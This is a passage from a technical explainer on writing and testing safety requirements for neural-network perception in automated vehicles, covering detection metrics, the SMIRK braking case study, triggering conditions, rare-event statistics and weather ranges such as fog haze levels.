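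That last step changes what the requirement controls. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, so a camera taking 10 frames a second records about 58 frames of each sign. If the detector misses 5% of those frames at random, it loses about three per sign, which is harmless. But a detector that misses one sign in twenty completely and detects the rest in every frame also has a 95% detection rate. A car that passed 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles could fail to stop at five of them.

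The same rule can also reject a detector that is good enough. At 50 km/h, a car braking gently at 2 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop. Ignoring reaction time, the detector could miss the sign in each of the first 22 frames, or 38% of the frames, and the car could still stop comfortably. A requirement written as an error pattern would avoid both problems. For example, it could limit detections that come too late for a comfortable stop to at most one approach in 10,000.

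Hawkins's limit on false detections has a similar weakness. It probably means that the component may report a nonexistent sign in at most 1% of frames. At 10 frames a second, the camera takes 36,000 frames an hour, so the limit permits about 360 false detections an hour.

The danger from these false detections depends on how they are grouped. Suppose the car stops only after five false detections in a row. If the errors are independent, it will stop by mistake about once in 280,000 hours. If they come from objects that the network consistently mistakes for a stop sign, such as an advertising board, 360 false frames are enough for about six complete approaches, so the car could brake unnecessarily six times an hour without the detector exceeding its limit.

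### From three requirements to one score

For the model itself, Hawkins replaces the limits on missed signs, false detections and position with a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, a score that combines several measures.

To judge position, testers calculate the intersection over union (IoU) of the network's box and the correct box. They divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover together, so identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Testers often count a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

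They then calculate precision, the share of the network's boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real signs that it finds. Both depend on the confidence threshold for reporting a sign. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for all thresholds, and mean average precision is its mean over all object classes. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU limits.

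Hawkins cautions that developers who use a combined score must understand how each part affects it. The following invented detectors, scored with an IoU limit of 0.5, show why.

| Detector | Average precision | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 90% of the signs without a false alarm, and never finds the rest | 0.90 | Misses the 95% requirement |
| Finds every sign, but one box in ten is false at every threshold | 0.90 | May raise too many false alarms |
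| Finds every sign without a false alarm, but draws each box with sides 71% of the correct length | 1.00 | May misjudge the distance |

The detector that finds only 90% of the signs is a counterexample to the conversion, because it satisfies the refined requirement but violates the allocated one. Average precision cannot exceed the highest recall a detector reaches, so requiring an average precision of at least 0.95 would rule this detector out. That requirement would still not be sufficient, because average precision covers all confidence thresholds, while the car uses only one, at which recall may be lower.

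If a detector produces false boxes, its score does not show whether it meets the 1% limit, because precision depends on which images the testers choose. Suppose a detector finds every sign and raises a false alarm in 1% of the frames without one. If the test set has 1,000 frames with a sign and 100,000 without, the detector produces 1,000 correct boxes and 1,000 false ones, a precision of 50%. Without the 100,000 empty frames, the same detector could have a precision of 100%.

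The detector with small boxes has a perfect score, but could fail the requirement to locate signs within 1.2 metres. If the car's software judges distance by the height of the box, a sign 80 metres away will seem to be about 113 metres away, an error of 33 metres. To keep the error within 1.2 metres at that distance, the box would need an IoU of about 0.97. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has the same IoU of 0.5 as the small box, but for a sign 75 centimetres wide the error is only 25 centimetres.

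The distance calculation that Hawkins requires would probably reveal the problem with small boxes, but not a detector that misses one sign in ten. Mean average precision is convenient for comparing candidate models during training, but the chosen model needs a separate test against each of the three allocated requirements, at the confidence threshold the car will use.

### SMIRK, a braking system with published results

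In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) went through this process for an entire system and published the software, data and safety case. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Its ODD is deliberately easy: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" is then meant to prevent needless braking. Its main part is a second network, trained to compress and reconstruct the training images. If it reconstructs a new image poorly, the image probably differs from the training data, so the system rejects the detection.

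Borg and colleagues set separate limits for different kinds of error. The table gives the results on test images that the developers had not used.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
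| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

A further requirement allowed a position error of 50 centimetres, and the largest error was 12.8.

The limit on five-image sequences restricts a simple error pattern by allowing at most one miss in half a second. The published result is weakest on this limit. The requirement states that 99% of sequences must comply, so at most 1% may fail, but the test allowed 3%. With the safety cage, 2.3% of sequences failed. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met the requirement, but this failure rate is above the 1% allowed by the requirement they wrote.

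The safety cage caused this failure. Within 80 metres, it reduced false positives from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were of people less than 50 metres away. About 92% of these were of one of the three figures in the test images, a male road worker, whom the system missed 2,600 times, up from 54. The overall 94.4% does not show that the system had a particular problem with one kind of person.

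Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. This is appropriate for a traffic cone, but if the object is a pedestrian, an error in a single image becomes a miss that lasts for the rest of the encounter, which is the kind of error most likely to cause a collision.

The drives in the simulator nevertheless went well. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the road worker. It hit the pedestrian in two, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. It did not brake for any of the spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids that it was supposed to ignore. Four drives are too few to estimate how often the car would fail to brake for the road worker, but they show that many missed images need not lead to a collision.

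Some of the image-level errors would have been harmless. Borg and colleagues counted a box as a false positive if its IoU was below 0.5, even when it contained part of a real pedestrian. Most of the false positives that remained with the safety cage in place were poorly fitting boxes for distant children, and braking for those children would have been correct.

The 96.1% is the number of correctly identified pedestrians divided by all the images within 80 metres, including 5,880 with no pedestrian. The detector found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that contained one. A requirement for "93% accuracy" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the 93% is a share of.

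Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in published guidance and checked that it worked for SMIRK. They used an earlier study as the basis for the limits on misses and false positives. They did not derive the limits from a tolerable accident rate. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a car maker would have to show why a detector that misses up to 7% of nearby pedestrians is safe enough.

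### Metrics that weight errors by danger

Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, found no common method for deciding when a car perceives its surroundings well enough. They examined a version of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, that called for at least the rates of false negatives and false positives and left other measures to the manufacturer. Researchers have since proposed many metrics that give more weight to dangerous errors.

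*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) proposes a metric, USC, that requires the predicted box to cover the whole object, both from the car's viewpoint and from above. The paper criticises two common measures, IoU and the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes, for treating many kinds of error alike. For example, the distance between the centres can be the same whether the predicted box ends half a metre in front of a parked van or half a metre inside it, but the first error keeps the car slightly too far away, while the second may cause it to drive into the van. The paper also compares USC with the collision rate in simulations where the car reacts to what it detects, which provides some evidence that a better score means fewer crashes.

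Another approach measures the effect on driving. Testers run the car's planning software twice, once with the detected objects and once with the real ones, and compare the planned paths. If the detector misses a pedestrian behind a fence, the path correctly stays the same. But *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) objects that this comparison does not give engineers a physical quantity they can interpret for an individual error. It proposes metrics that do, and applies them only to images that contain an error. In its example, a tracker reported a nonexistent object about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The object appears in 39 images, so an ordinary count would treat it the same as 39 single-image false alarms spread over a day's driving.

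Other metrics combine several aspects of danger into one score. The metric in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) accounts for an object's speed, direction, distance and size, and the damage a collision with it could cause. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together from 0 to 1, for single images or sequences, but states that the result cannot guarantee that a vehicle is safe.

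These scores are better than mean average precision for deciding which of two detectors is less dangerous. But in a combined score, good results elsewhere can still obscure a serious weakness, and a value such as 0.93 has no unit linking it to an accident rate. To find out whether the taxi's detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 20,000 encounters, the testers still have to define the pattern that makes up a miss and count how often it occurs.

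## How are triggering conditions found and written into requirements?

The number of pedestrians a detector misses shows engineers how often it fails, but not in which circumstances. They need to know the circumstances before they can address the misses, so ISO 21448 requires them to identify triggering conditions and judge how the system responds to them.

### Combinations of ordinary things

A single unfamiliar object can cause an error. UL's *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates the causal model of ISO/PAS 8800 with a kind of animal that is missing from the training data. The triggering condition is the presence of that animal on the road.

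More often, several ordinary conditions have to occur together. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe a triggering condition as a combination of scenario conditions that makes a component produce a hazardous error. If the error is a missed object, the combination includes the object and whatever helps hide it.

Suppose the taxi's detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 on an ordinary night. A dark coat, a wet road or oncoming headlights alone raises this to at most three in 100,000. But when all three occur together, the pedestrian's outline disappears among the reflections, and the detector misses one in 100. Engineers who tested each condition separately would find nothing alarming. They cannot test every combination either, because 30 yes-or-no conditions already give 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

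Triggering conditions are also specific to a system. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it on rain or construction zones. The same clothing might make people easier to detect for a system trained on many yellow raincoats. Triggering conditions found for an earlier model are therefore only candidates for the next one.

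Some conditions make an error more dangerous without causing it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the example of road friction, which affects braking and therefore the severity of a collision. It does not affect what the camera records, so it cannot make a camera-based detector miss anyone.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them.

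| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian in daylight, whom the detector reliably finds | Area 2: a pedestrian in low sun, after engineers have discovered the weakness |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unforeseen scene that the car would handle well | Area 3: an unforeseen combination in which the car would not brake |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers shrink area 2 by improving the system or restricting its use. They shrink area 3 by discovering the scenarios in it, but this only moves those scenarios into area 2, where they remain hazardous until engineers act on them.

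According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, engineers following the standard first analyse the design for triggering conditions. They then test the known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones, and evaluate the remaining risk. They keep searching after the cars are on the road.

### Guide words

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to find out how a plant could deviate from its design. They divide the plant into parts, list the quantities that describe each part, such as pressure, and combine every quantity with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". The procedure is deliberately mechanical, so that the analysts also consider deviations they would not have thought of.

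Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They followed the light from its source through the air to the objects and on to the camera's lens, its electronics and the algorithm. Along this path they identified seven places where information can be lost, described by 52 parameters. They combined each parameter with 17 guide words and asked what each of the 884 combinations could mean. For example, "no" applied to an object's texture suggests a blank surface on which an algorithm cannot tell one point from another. In the published *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, "more" applied to the number of light sources leads to a scene with too few shadows, which can confuse algorithms that rely on them.

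According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts spent a year on the analysis and produced a list of 947 entries. Zendel and colleagues then used the list to examine three public test sets for stereo vision, which calculates distances from two cameras. They judged 289 of the listed hazards relevant. KITTI, a set of street scenes, contained examples of 76 of these, the most of the three sets, but had no example of nearly three quarters of them.

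They also checked whether the hazards caused errors. Six algorithms made between 1.05 and 2.23 times as many errors in the parts of the images that the experts had marked as in the images overall. The list therefore predicts difficulty, though sometimes only weakly. However, none of the six algorithms was a neural network. An analysis of light and lenses can show that glare will be a problem for a trained detector, but it would probably not reveal a problem with yellow clothing, which comes from the choice of training images.

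A later HAZOP helps assess whether a second sensor fails together with the camera. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023) linked 136 lidar hazards to known camera hazards. They used a program to select 3,455 frames with poor visibility from about 41,000 in a public driving dataset, and inspected the lidar data for each.

| Problem in the camera image | Frames selected | Frames with severely degraded lidar data |
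|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,691 | 4 (0.1%) |
| Particles, often spray from cars on wet motorways | 639 | 181 (28%) |
| Underexposure | 125 | 14 (11%) |

Lidar seems to complement a camera well in bright light but much less well in spray. The figures measure sensor data quality, not missed pedestrians, and much of the overexposure came from bright sky without the sun in view. Engineers could still use the figures to decide where to look for cases in which both sensors miss the same pedestrian, which make the pair less effective than it seems.

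### Following the control loop

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the accidents that engineers want to prevent rather than from the sensor. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls the car and what information each controller receives. For every control action, such as braking, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, perform it when it is not needed, perform it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. They then look for reasons the controller might act in each dangerous way, including a false picture of the surroundings.

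SMIRK, the simulated braking system, never rechecks an object it has rejected. If it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, an analyst who looks for a false picture would trace the failure to an earlier rejection. The triggering condition is then a person who looks unusual when the radar first detects her, perhaps because a hedge hides her legs, even if every later image is clear.

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) report in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that ISO 21448 recommends exploratory methods such as STPA when engineers do not understand well enough how the system and its surroundings interact. They also note that STPA does not measure how strongly a condition affects the system. Its results, like those of HAZOP, are candidate triggering conditions that still need testing.

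### Searching in simulation

Random simulated drives consist mostly of uneventful traffic, so engineers use search programs that steer the simulation towards dangerous events. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) compared such searches with random sampling. Random sampling produced a rare event with a probability of 5.6 × 10^-4. An established search method raised this to 4.07 × 10^-2, about 73 times as high, and the paper's own method raised it to 3.36 × 10^-2.

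The search produces dangerous situations far more often than real traffic does, so these are not accident rates. To estimate a real rate, engineers have to reduce the weight of each result according to how much the search over-represents that situation. If the search generates a situation 1,000 times as often as real traffic does, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This correction works only if engineers know how common the situation is on real roads.

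*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a newer approach in which a structured text file specifies the layout of objects in each scene. The Unity game engine builds the scene, and the navigation software has to find a way through it. If the software violates the safety limits, the framework flags the scene as area 3 and stores the file with the measurements as evidence for the safety case. Anyone can later rebuild the scene from the file, which makes it more useful than a vague report that the car "struggled with clutter". But such layouts are better for describing hidden objects and narrow passages than glare on a lens.

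When a system fails in a scene, most of the scene's details probably had nothing to do with the failure, so engineers still have to isolate the triggering condition. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) proposes measuring how the function performs without the suspected condition, then adding the condition and finding the threshold at which it begins to affect the output. In the night-time example, engineers would keep the road and the pedestrian the same and vary the coat, the water and the headlights, separately and together.

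### Weak subsets in recorded data

Engineers can also use a program to search existing test results for groups of images on which the model does badly. The program groups images by labels such as the time of day, or by similarities in the numbers the network computes from them, and lists the groups with the most misses. People then look at the images and try to work out what they have in common. Such a search should find groups like the images of the male road worker, which SMIRK's safety cage often rejected.

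A program that examines enough groups will find some that look bad by chance. If it compares 1,000 groups and wrongly flags 1% of those with no real weakness, it will produce about ten false leads. Engineers therefore need to confirm each suspected condition on new images.

Adee and colleagues, whose main authors work at Bosch, combined such a search with expert judgement. They had about 20,000 labelled instances from a car with four lidar sensors, driven mostly on European motorways, and a neural network that detected objects in the data. Their method has five steps:

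1. Experts list the conditions that they expect to cause misses. In the example in the paper, these are reflections, objects that are partly hidden, and objects cut off at the edge of the view.
2. A statistical model learns from part of the data how often the network misses an object under each combination of these conditions.
3. A program looks in the rest of the data for scenes with more surprising results than the model can explain.
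4. The experts inspect these scenes and suggest what is missing from their list. Some scenes turn out to be acceptable chance events.
5. They add the suggested condition to the model and repeat the test. If fewer scenes are now surprising, the suggestion has some support, but the experts make the final decision.

The experts' suggestions included traffic density, cars loaded on a trailer, and mistakes in the labels, which are a problem with the reference data and not the detector. Traffic density shows why the experts are needed. It may cause misses by itself, or only because cars in dense traffic block each other from view, and the engineers would respond differently in each case.

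The method can find conditions missing from the experts' list but not conditions missing from the recordings. It also needs labels for every new condition before the test can be repeated.

### Data from the road

Cars in service encounter combinations of conditions that no analyst has imagined, but only rarely. *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes that each additional hour of fleet driving consists mostly of common scenarios, so rare events become increasingly expensive to collect. It instead turns other people's dashcam videos into simulations in which the driving software can react. Its benchmark uses road works, where unusual objects, lane layouts and behaviour tend to occur together. A single scene can contain traffic cones, markings that contradict the map and a worker directing traffic by hand.

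Engineers also need to know which conditions the fleet has already covered. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes labelling every section of a fleet's driving logs with one of 21 driving behaviours and the conditions at the time. If a combination, such as giving way to pedestrians at night in snow, appeared nowhere in the logs, engineers would know to collect more data on it. The paper leaves this use of the labels to future work.

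A more basic problem with field data is that a car does not record a pedestrian it has failed to detect. Somebody has to identify the failure from other evidence, such as a disagreement between two sensors, sudden braking by the driver, or a near miss. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* recommends that companies investigate near misses systematically, as aviation does, because they are usually much more common than accidents.

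### Weighting conditions by frequency

Engineers cannot work on every condition at once, so they have to estimate how much each contributes. Suppose low sun is present in 2% of the taxi's critical encounters and makes the detector miss 1% of those pedestrians, while the miss rate is 10^-5 in all other encounters. The two contributions are:

- low sun: 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 × 10^-4
- everything else: 0.98 × 10^-5 = 9.8 × 10^-6

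The overall miss rate is about 2.1 × 10^-4, more than four times the taxi's limit of 5 × 10^-5. Low sun accounts for 95% of the misses, so halving the misses in ordinary light would lower the total by only about 2%. To meet the limit by improving the detector in low sun alone, the developers would have to reduce its miss rate there from one in 100 to one in 500.

A very rare condition matters little by itself. If a condition occurs in one encounter in a million and the detector always misses the pedestrian when it does, that condition uses up 2% of the limit, but fifty such conditions would use up all of it.

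The frequencies of triggering conditions are often harder to obtain than the miss rates. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* points out that existing weather, traffic and accident records do not show these frequencies directly, and that the conditions depend on each other. Suppose 40% of pedestrians at night wear dark coats, 20% cross on wet roads and 30% have headlights behind them. If these conditions were independent, all three would coincide in 2.4% of encounters. If 60% of people wear dark coats on wet nights, because those nights are mostly in winter, the figure is 3.6%.

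### Four forms of requirement

Once engineers know about a condition, they can write it into a requirement in several ways. The examples use low sun, with invented figures.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Identify and report | The developers shall report every condition in which the detector misses more than one pedestrian in 2,000 encounters, with an estimate of how common the condition is. |
| Meet a rate under a named condition | When the sun is less than 15° above the horizon and within 20° of the pedestrian's direction, the detector shall miss at most one pedestrian in 500 encounters. |
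| Detect and hand over | If glare reduces the camera's range to less than 60 metres, the system shall detect this within half a second, slow down and ask the driver to take over. |
| Exclude from the ODD | The taxi shall not enter a street on which it would face a sun less than 10° above the horizon. |

A requirement to identify and report triggering conditions applies to the developers' work rather than to the detector. Only this form of requirement can cover conditions nobody has thought of yet. An assessor can check whether the team searched thoroughly, but not whether it found every condition.

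An error-rate limit for a named condition has the form Burton recommends for learned components, in which the output must satisfy a guarantee whenever the input satisfies certain assumptions. Such a limit prevents good results in ordinary light from hiding bad ones in low sun. The condition has to be measurable, so "low sun" is too vague. Even a version that specifies angles requires testers to know the time, place and camera direction for every recording.

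The requirement to hand over depends on a second detector, which recognises glare and can itself fail. If it recognised 90% of the dangerous cases and the car then handled those safely, the taxi's miss rate would fall to about 3 × 10^-5, which is within the limit. A driverless taxi has nobody to hand over to, so it would have to slow down or stop. According to Hoss and colleagues, the UN rules for automated lane keeping already require a system to detect conditions that reduce its field of view.

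Exclusion works unusually well for low sun because a car can calculate the sun's position from the clock and its own location, but it would inconvenience passengers who want to travel west on a winter afternoon. Exclusion doesn't work for dark coats, because the operator can't control what pedestrians wear and the car would have to detect the person before it could notice the coat. For such conditions, engineers have to improve detection or make the taxi drive more slowly at night.

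### Estimating what remains undiscovered

Engineers can never prove that a list of triggering conditions is complete, but they can use the pattern of those already found to estimate how much is missing. Two statistical methods are suited to this.

The Good–Turing method estimates the share of future misses that will come from undiscovered conditions. It divides the number of conditions seen exactly once by the total number of misses. If many of the known conditions have caused only one miss each, there are probably many more that have not caused one yet. Suppose the taxi's engineers have traced 200 misses to 40 conditions, of which 12 caused just one miss each. The estimated share is 12/200, or 6%. The method doesn't estimate how many undiscovered conditions would account for that 6%.

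Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many triggering conditions exist, including those not yet found. Suppose one team finds 40 conditions using guide words, another finds 30 by searching recorded data, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all conditions, there are 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten are still to be found.

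This calculation rests on the assumption that finding a condition by one method doesn't change the chance that the other will find it. In practice, both teams are likely to find the obvious conditions, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of how many conditions remain unfound too low.

Both methods also depend on how the engineers define a condition. If they count "dark coat at dusk" and "dark jacket at night" as separate conditions, the number of conditions seen only once rises, and so does the Good–Turing estimate. Some weaknesses may be impossible to name. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case can be a recognisable traffic situation or a change in a small patch of pixels, and that nobody can anticipate all such cases.

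### The objection from heavy tails

The most serious doubt about this approach is that there may be too many rare conditions to find. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if its rare events are together too frequent to ignore. In a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) illustrated the consequences with two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles.

| | 100 possible surprises | 100,000 possible surprises |
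|---|---|---|
| How often each one occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Share discovered in a billion test miles | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those | Very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, a billion miles of testing and a thousand successful repairs leave the car almost as dangerous as before. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* applies this objection to ISO 21448. If triggering conditions have a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3) before deployment may cost more than any company can afford, even if the car handles every known hazard well.

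With Good–Turing estimation, the engineers could at least tell which situation they are in. After 100 million miles, each car would have met about 100 surprises. About 37 of these would be of a kind seen only once if there were 100 possible surprises, and nearly all would be if there were 100,000. In the second case, the engineers would know long before a billion miles that repairing surprises one by one was hopeless, though they would still need another way to make the car safe.

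One reply is that rare cases are not necessarily difficult. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* notes that a network may handle a rare case well even if its developers never saw one like it. For example, a detector may still recognise a pedestrian dressed as a penguin as a person. This means that fewer surprises are dangerous, but Koopman's example already counts only the dangerous ones.

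Fixing failures under many conditions at once is more promising. Koopman wrote in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations helps. For example, a better low-light camera could help with dark coats, dark umbrellas and unlit bicycles, including combinations nobody has listed. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* is more pessimistic, arguing that rare problems differ in kind, so solving one does not solve the others. Engineers can test this for their own detector by fixing its misses under one condition and checking whether misses under other conditions also become rarer.

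A third possibility is to extrapolate from common events to rare ones. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a formula with only one or two parameters describes the variation in how people and automated vehicles drive, including its rare extremes. If perception errors followed a similar law, engineers could estimate the danger from rare errors without observing them all. But the finding concerns driving behaviour, and there is no obvious reason why missed detections caused by raincoats and trailers should follow such a simple formula.

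Koopman now thinks that the training problem will probably not be solved in the foreseeable future. He argues that robotaxi companies have in effect accepted this by employing remote assistants who help when a car is unsure. This only works if the car detects that it needs help, and he warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not been trained for. The assistant may also need tens of seconds to understand the scene. That is acceptable when a taxi is waiting at confusing road works, but when a pedestrian steps into the road, the car may have only two seconds to react. For pedestrian detection, the car itself therefore needs protection against undiscovered conditions, either another sensor with different weaknesses or a speed low enough to avoid a collision even if it detects the pedestrian late.

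## How is robustness to weather and light specified and tested?

Car makers know before development starts that a pedestrian detector will face rain, fog, glare and darkness. For each condition, engineers have to specify the variable, its unit, its range and the performance the detector must keep throughout that range. A requirement that the detector "works in rain" is useless because it covers both drizzle and a cloudburst and does not limit the number of misses. Once the requirement is set, testers have to find or produce weather that matches the specified values.

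### Units and ranges

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), written mainly for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions, divides an ODD into three categories: scenery (fixed things such as roads and junctions), dynamic elements (traffic and the car itself) and environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity). BSI's *PAS 1883:2020* (2020), an earlier British specification with the same three categories, gives units and some suggested limits.

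| Condition | Unit | Suggested limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Millimetres per hour | Light below 2.5, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, cloudburst above 100 |
| Snow | Visibility | Light above 1 km, moderate from 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
| Fog | Meteorological optical range in metres, the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength | None |
| Ambient light | Lux | Day above 2,000, night below 1, "low-ambient" between them |
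| Sun | Degrees above the horizon, and position in front of, behind or beside the car | None |

A rainfall figure is hard to interpret without its measurement period. Ten minutes of rain at 60 mm/h followed by 50 dry minutes averages 10 mm/h over the hour, so an hourly record would show heavy rain even though the car drove through violent rain. BSI therefore requires an ODD to state the time and area over which the figure applies. It adds that the effect on the car may also depend on drop size, since the same amount of water can fall as many small drops or a few large ones.

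BSI's definitions of day and night leave a wide gap between their light limits. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) lists about 1,000 lux for a normal overcast day and 20 lux for a public area with dark surroundings, and both levels fall in that gap. Read strictly, a car maker's promise of only "day and night" operation would therefore exclude overcast days and many lit streets after dark.

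With these units, engineers could write this requirement for the driverless taxi (the figures are invented): "In rain of up to 10 mm/h, averaged over one minute, with a meteorological optical range of at least 200 metres and ambient light of at least 5 lux, the detector shall miss at most one pedestrian in 20,000 critical encounters." As with low sun, the limit has to apply separately to wet and dry weather.

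A list of ranges can also include combinations of conditions that the system can't handle. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) points out that the permitted conditions often fill only part of the region that the ranges enclose. The taxi might cope with 10 mm/h of rain at noon and with 5 lux on a dry night, but not with 10 mm/h of rain at 5 lux. Engineers can exclude such combinations by writing exceptions, as in a BSI example that permits motorways except in rain.

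They also have to decide how to treat conditions that the ODD does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, a format for writing ODDs. Restrictive mode excludes any condition the ODD does not name, and permissive mode includes it. If the taxi's ODD does not mention hail, the car may drive in hail only under permissive mode. Restrictive mode is safer for a learned component, since its developers have probably not tested it in conditions that nobody thought of.

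ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the conditions in the place where the car will work. If the taxi's ODD ends at 200 metres of visibility and visibility in its city falls to 100 metres on some mornings, the car needs a safe response to fog that it was never designed to drive in. ISO therefore considers it important to test scenarios outside the ODD too.

### 1,728 kinds of image

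Hawkins describes a stop-sign detector that must keep a mean average precision of 0.90 across six features of its surroundings, a list he calls simplified.

| Feature | Levels | What the levels leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | How many mm/h |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high | Visibility in metres |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 | What the angle is measured from |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | How many lux |
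| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% | Which part of the sign is hidden |
| Damage | None, minor, severe | Where minor ends |

Two testers could label the same wet street "low" and "medium" without either being wrong. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), written for railways, also uses words, grading fog, rain and snow as "strong, low, no", although it notes that engineers can calculate the sun's position exactly. Words make it quicker to label thousands of images, but a car on the road cannot compare "medium rain" with a reading from its rain sensor.

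The levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and one of Hawkins's data requirements is to include samples of every viable one. His dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. If the types were equally common, about 1,200 images would show stop signs, fewer than the number of combinations. The developers set aside a fifth of the images for internal testing, or about 240 stop signs. Even if each of these showed a different combination, 86% of the combinations would be missing from the test.

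Hawkins does not define "viable". Some combinations are rare or impossible, and excluding them shortens the list, but if only a quarter remained there would still be 432. Testing one image of each would also show very little, because a detector that recognises one damaged sign in fog may miss the next.

A less demanding goal is to cover every pair of levels, such as high rain with dark surroundings. There are 183 such pairs, and because each image covers 15 of them, a few dozen well-chosen images could cover them all. But this method can miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as a dark coat, a wet road and oncoming headlights. Hawkins's team sensibly supplements its verification data with images of combinations that experts say trouble human drivers or earlier automated vehicles, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

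The dataset contained too few images with heavy rain, so the developers created more. They used simple formulas for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, then checked a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. This check can catch rain that looks wrong to a person, but it cannot show that the network reacts to artificial rain as it would to real rain.

### What a haze level of 0.5 means in fog

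Hawkins considers fog particularly difficult for this detector and tests it with a method by Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. The method mixes every pixel of a clear image with a single haze colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × original pixel + ε × haze colour

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a uniform grey or white. A program varies ε to find the lowest value at which the network makes an error. According to Hawkins, the chosen model kept the required precision of 0.90 up to ε = 0.5.

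The visibility in metres that corresponds to a given ε can be estimated from the definition of meteorological optical range, though neither Hawkins nor Paterson and colleagues make this conversion. In uniform fog, the share of a sign's own light that reaches the camera is 0.05^(d/V), where d is the distance to the sign and V is the optical range. The rest of what the camera records is light scattered by the fog, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(d/V). When ε is 0.5, V is 4.3 times d.

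The visibility in fog that corresponds to a haze level of 0.5 therefore depends on how far away the sign is. It is about 350 metres for a sign at 80 metres, the limit of Hawkins's required range, and 86 metres for a sign at 20 metres. The table gives the haze level at other distances, including the 48 metres that a car needs to stop gently from 50 km/h.

| Visibility | Sign at 80 m | Sign at 48 m | Sign at 20 m |
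|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 350 m | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 200 m | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 50 m | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

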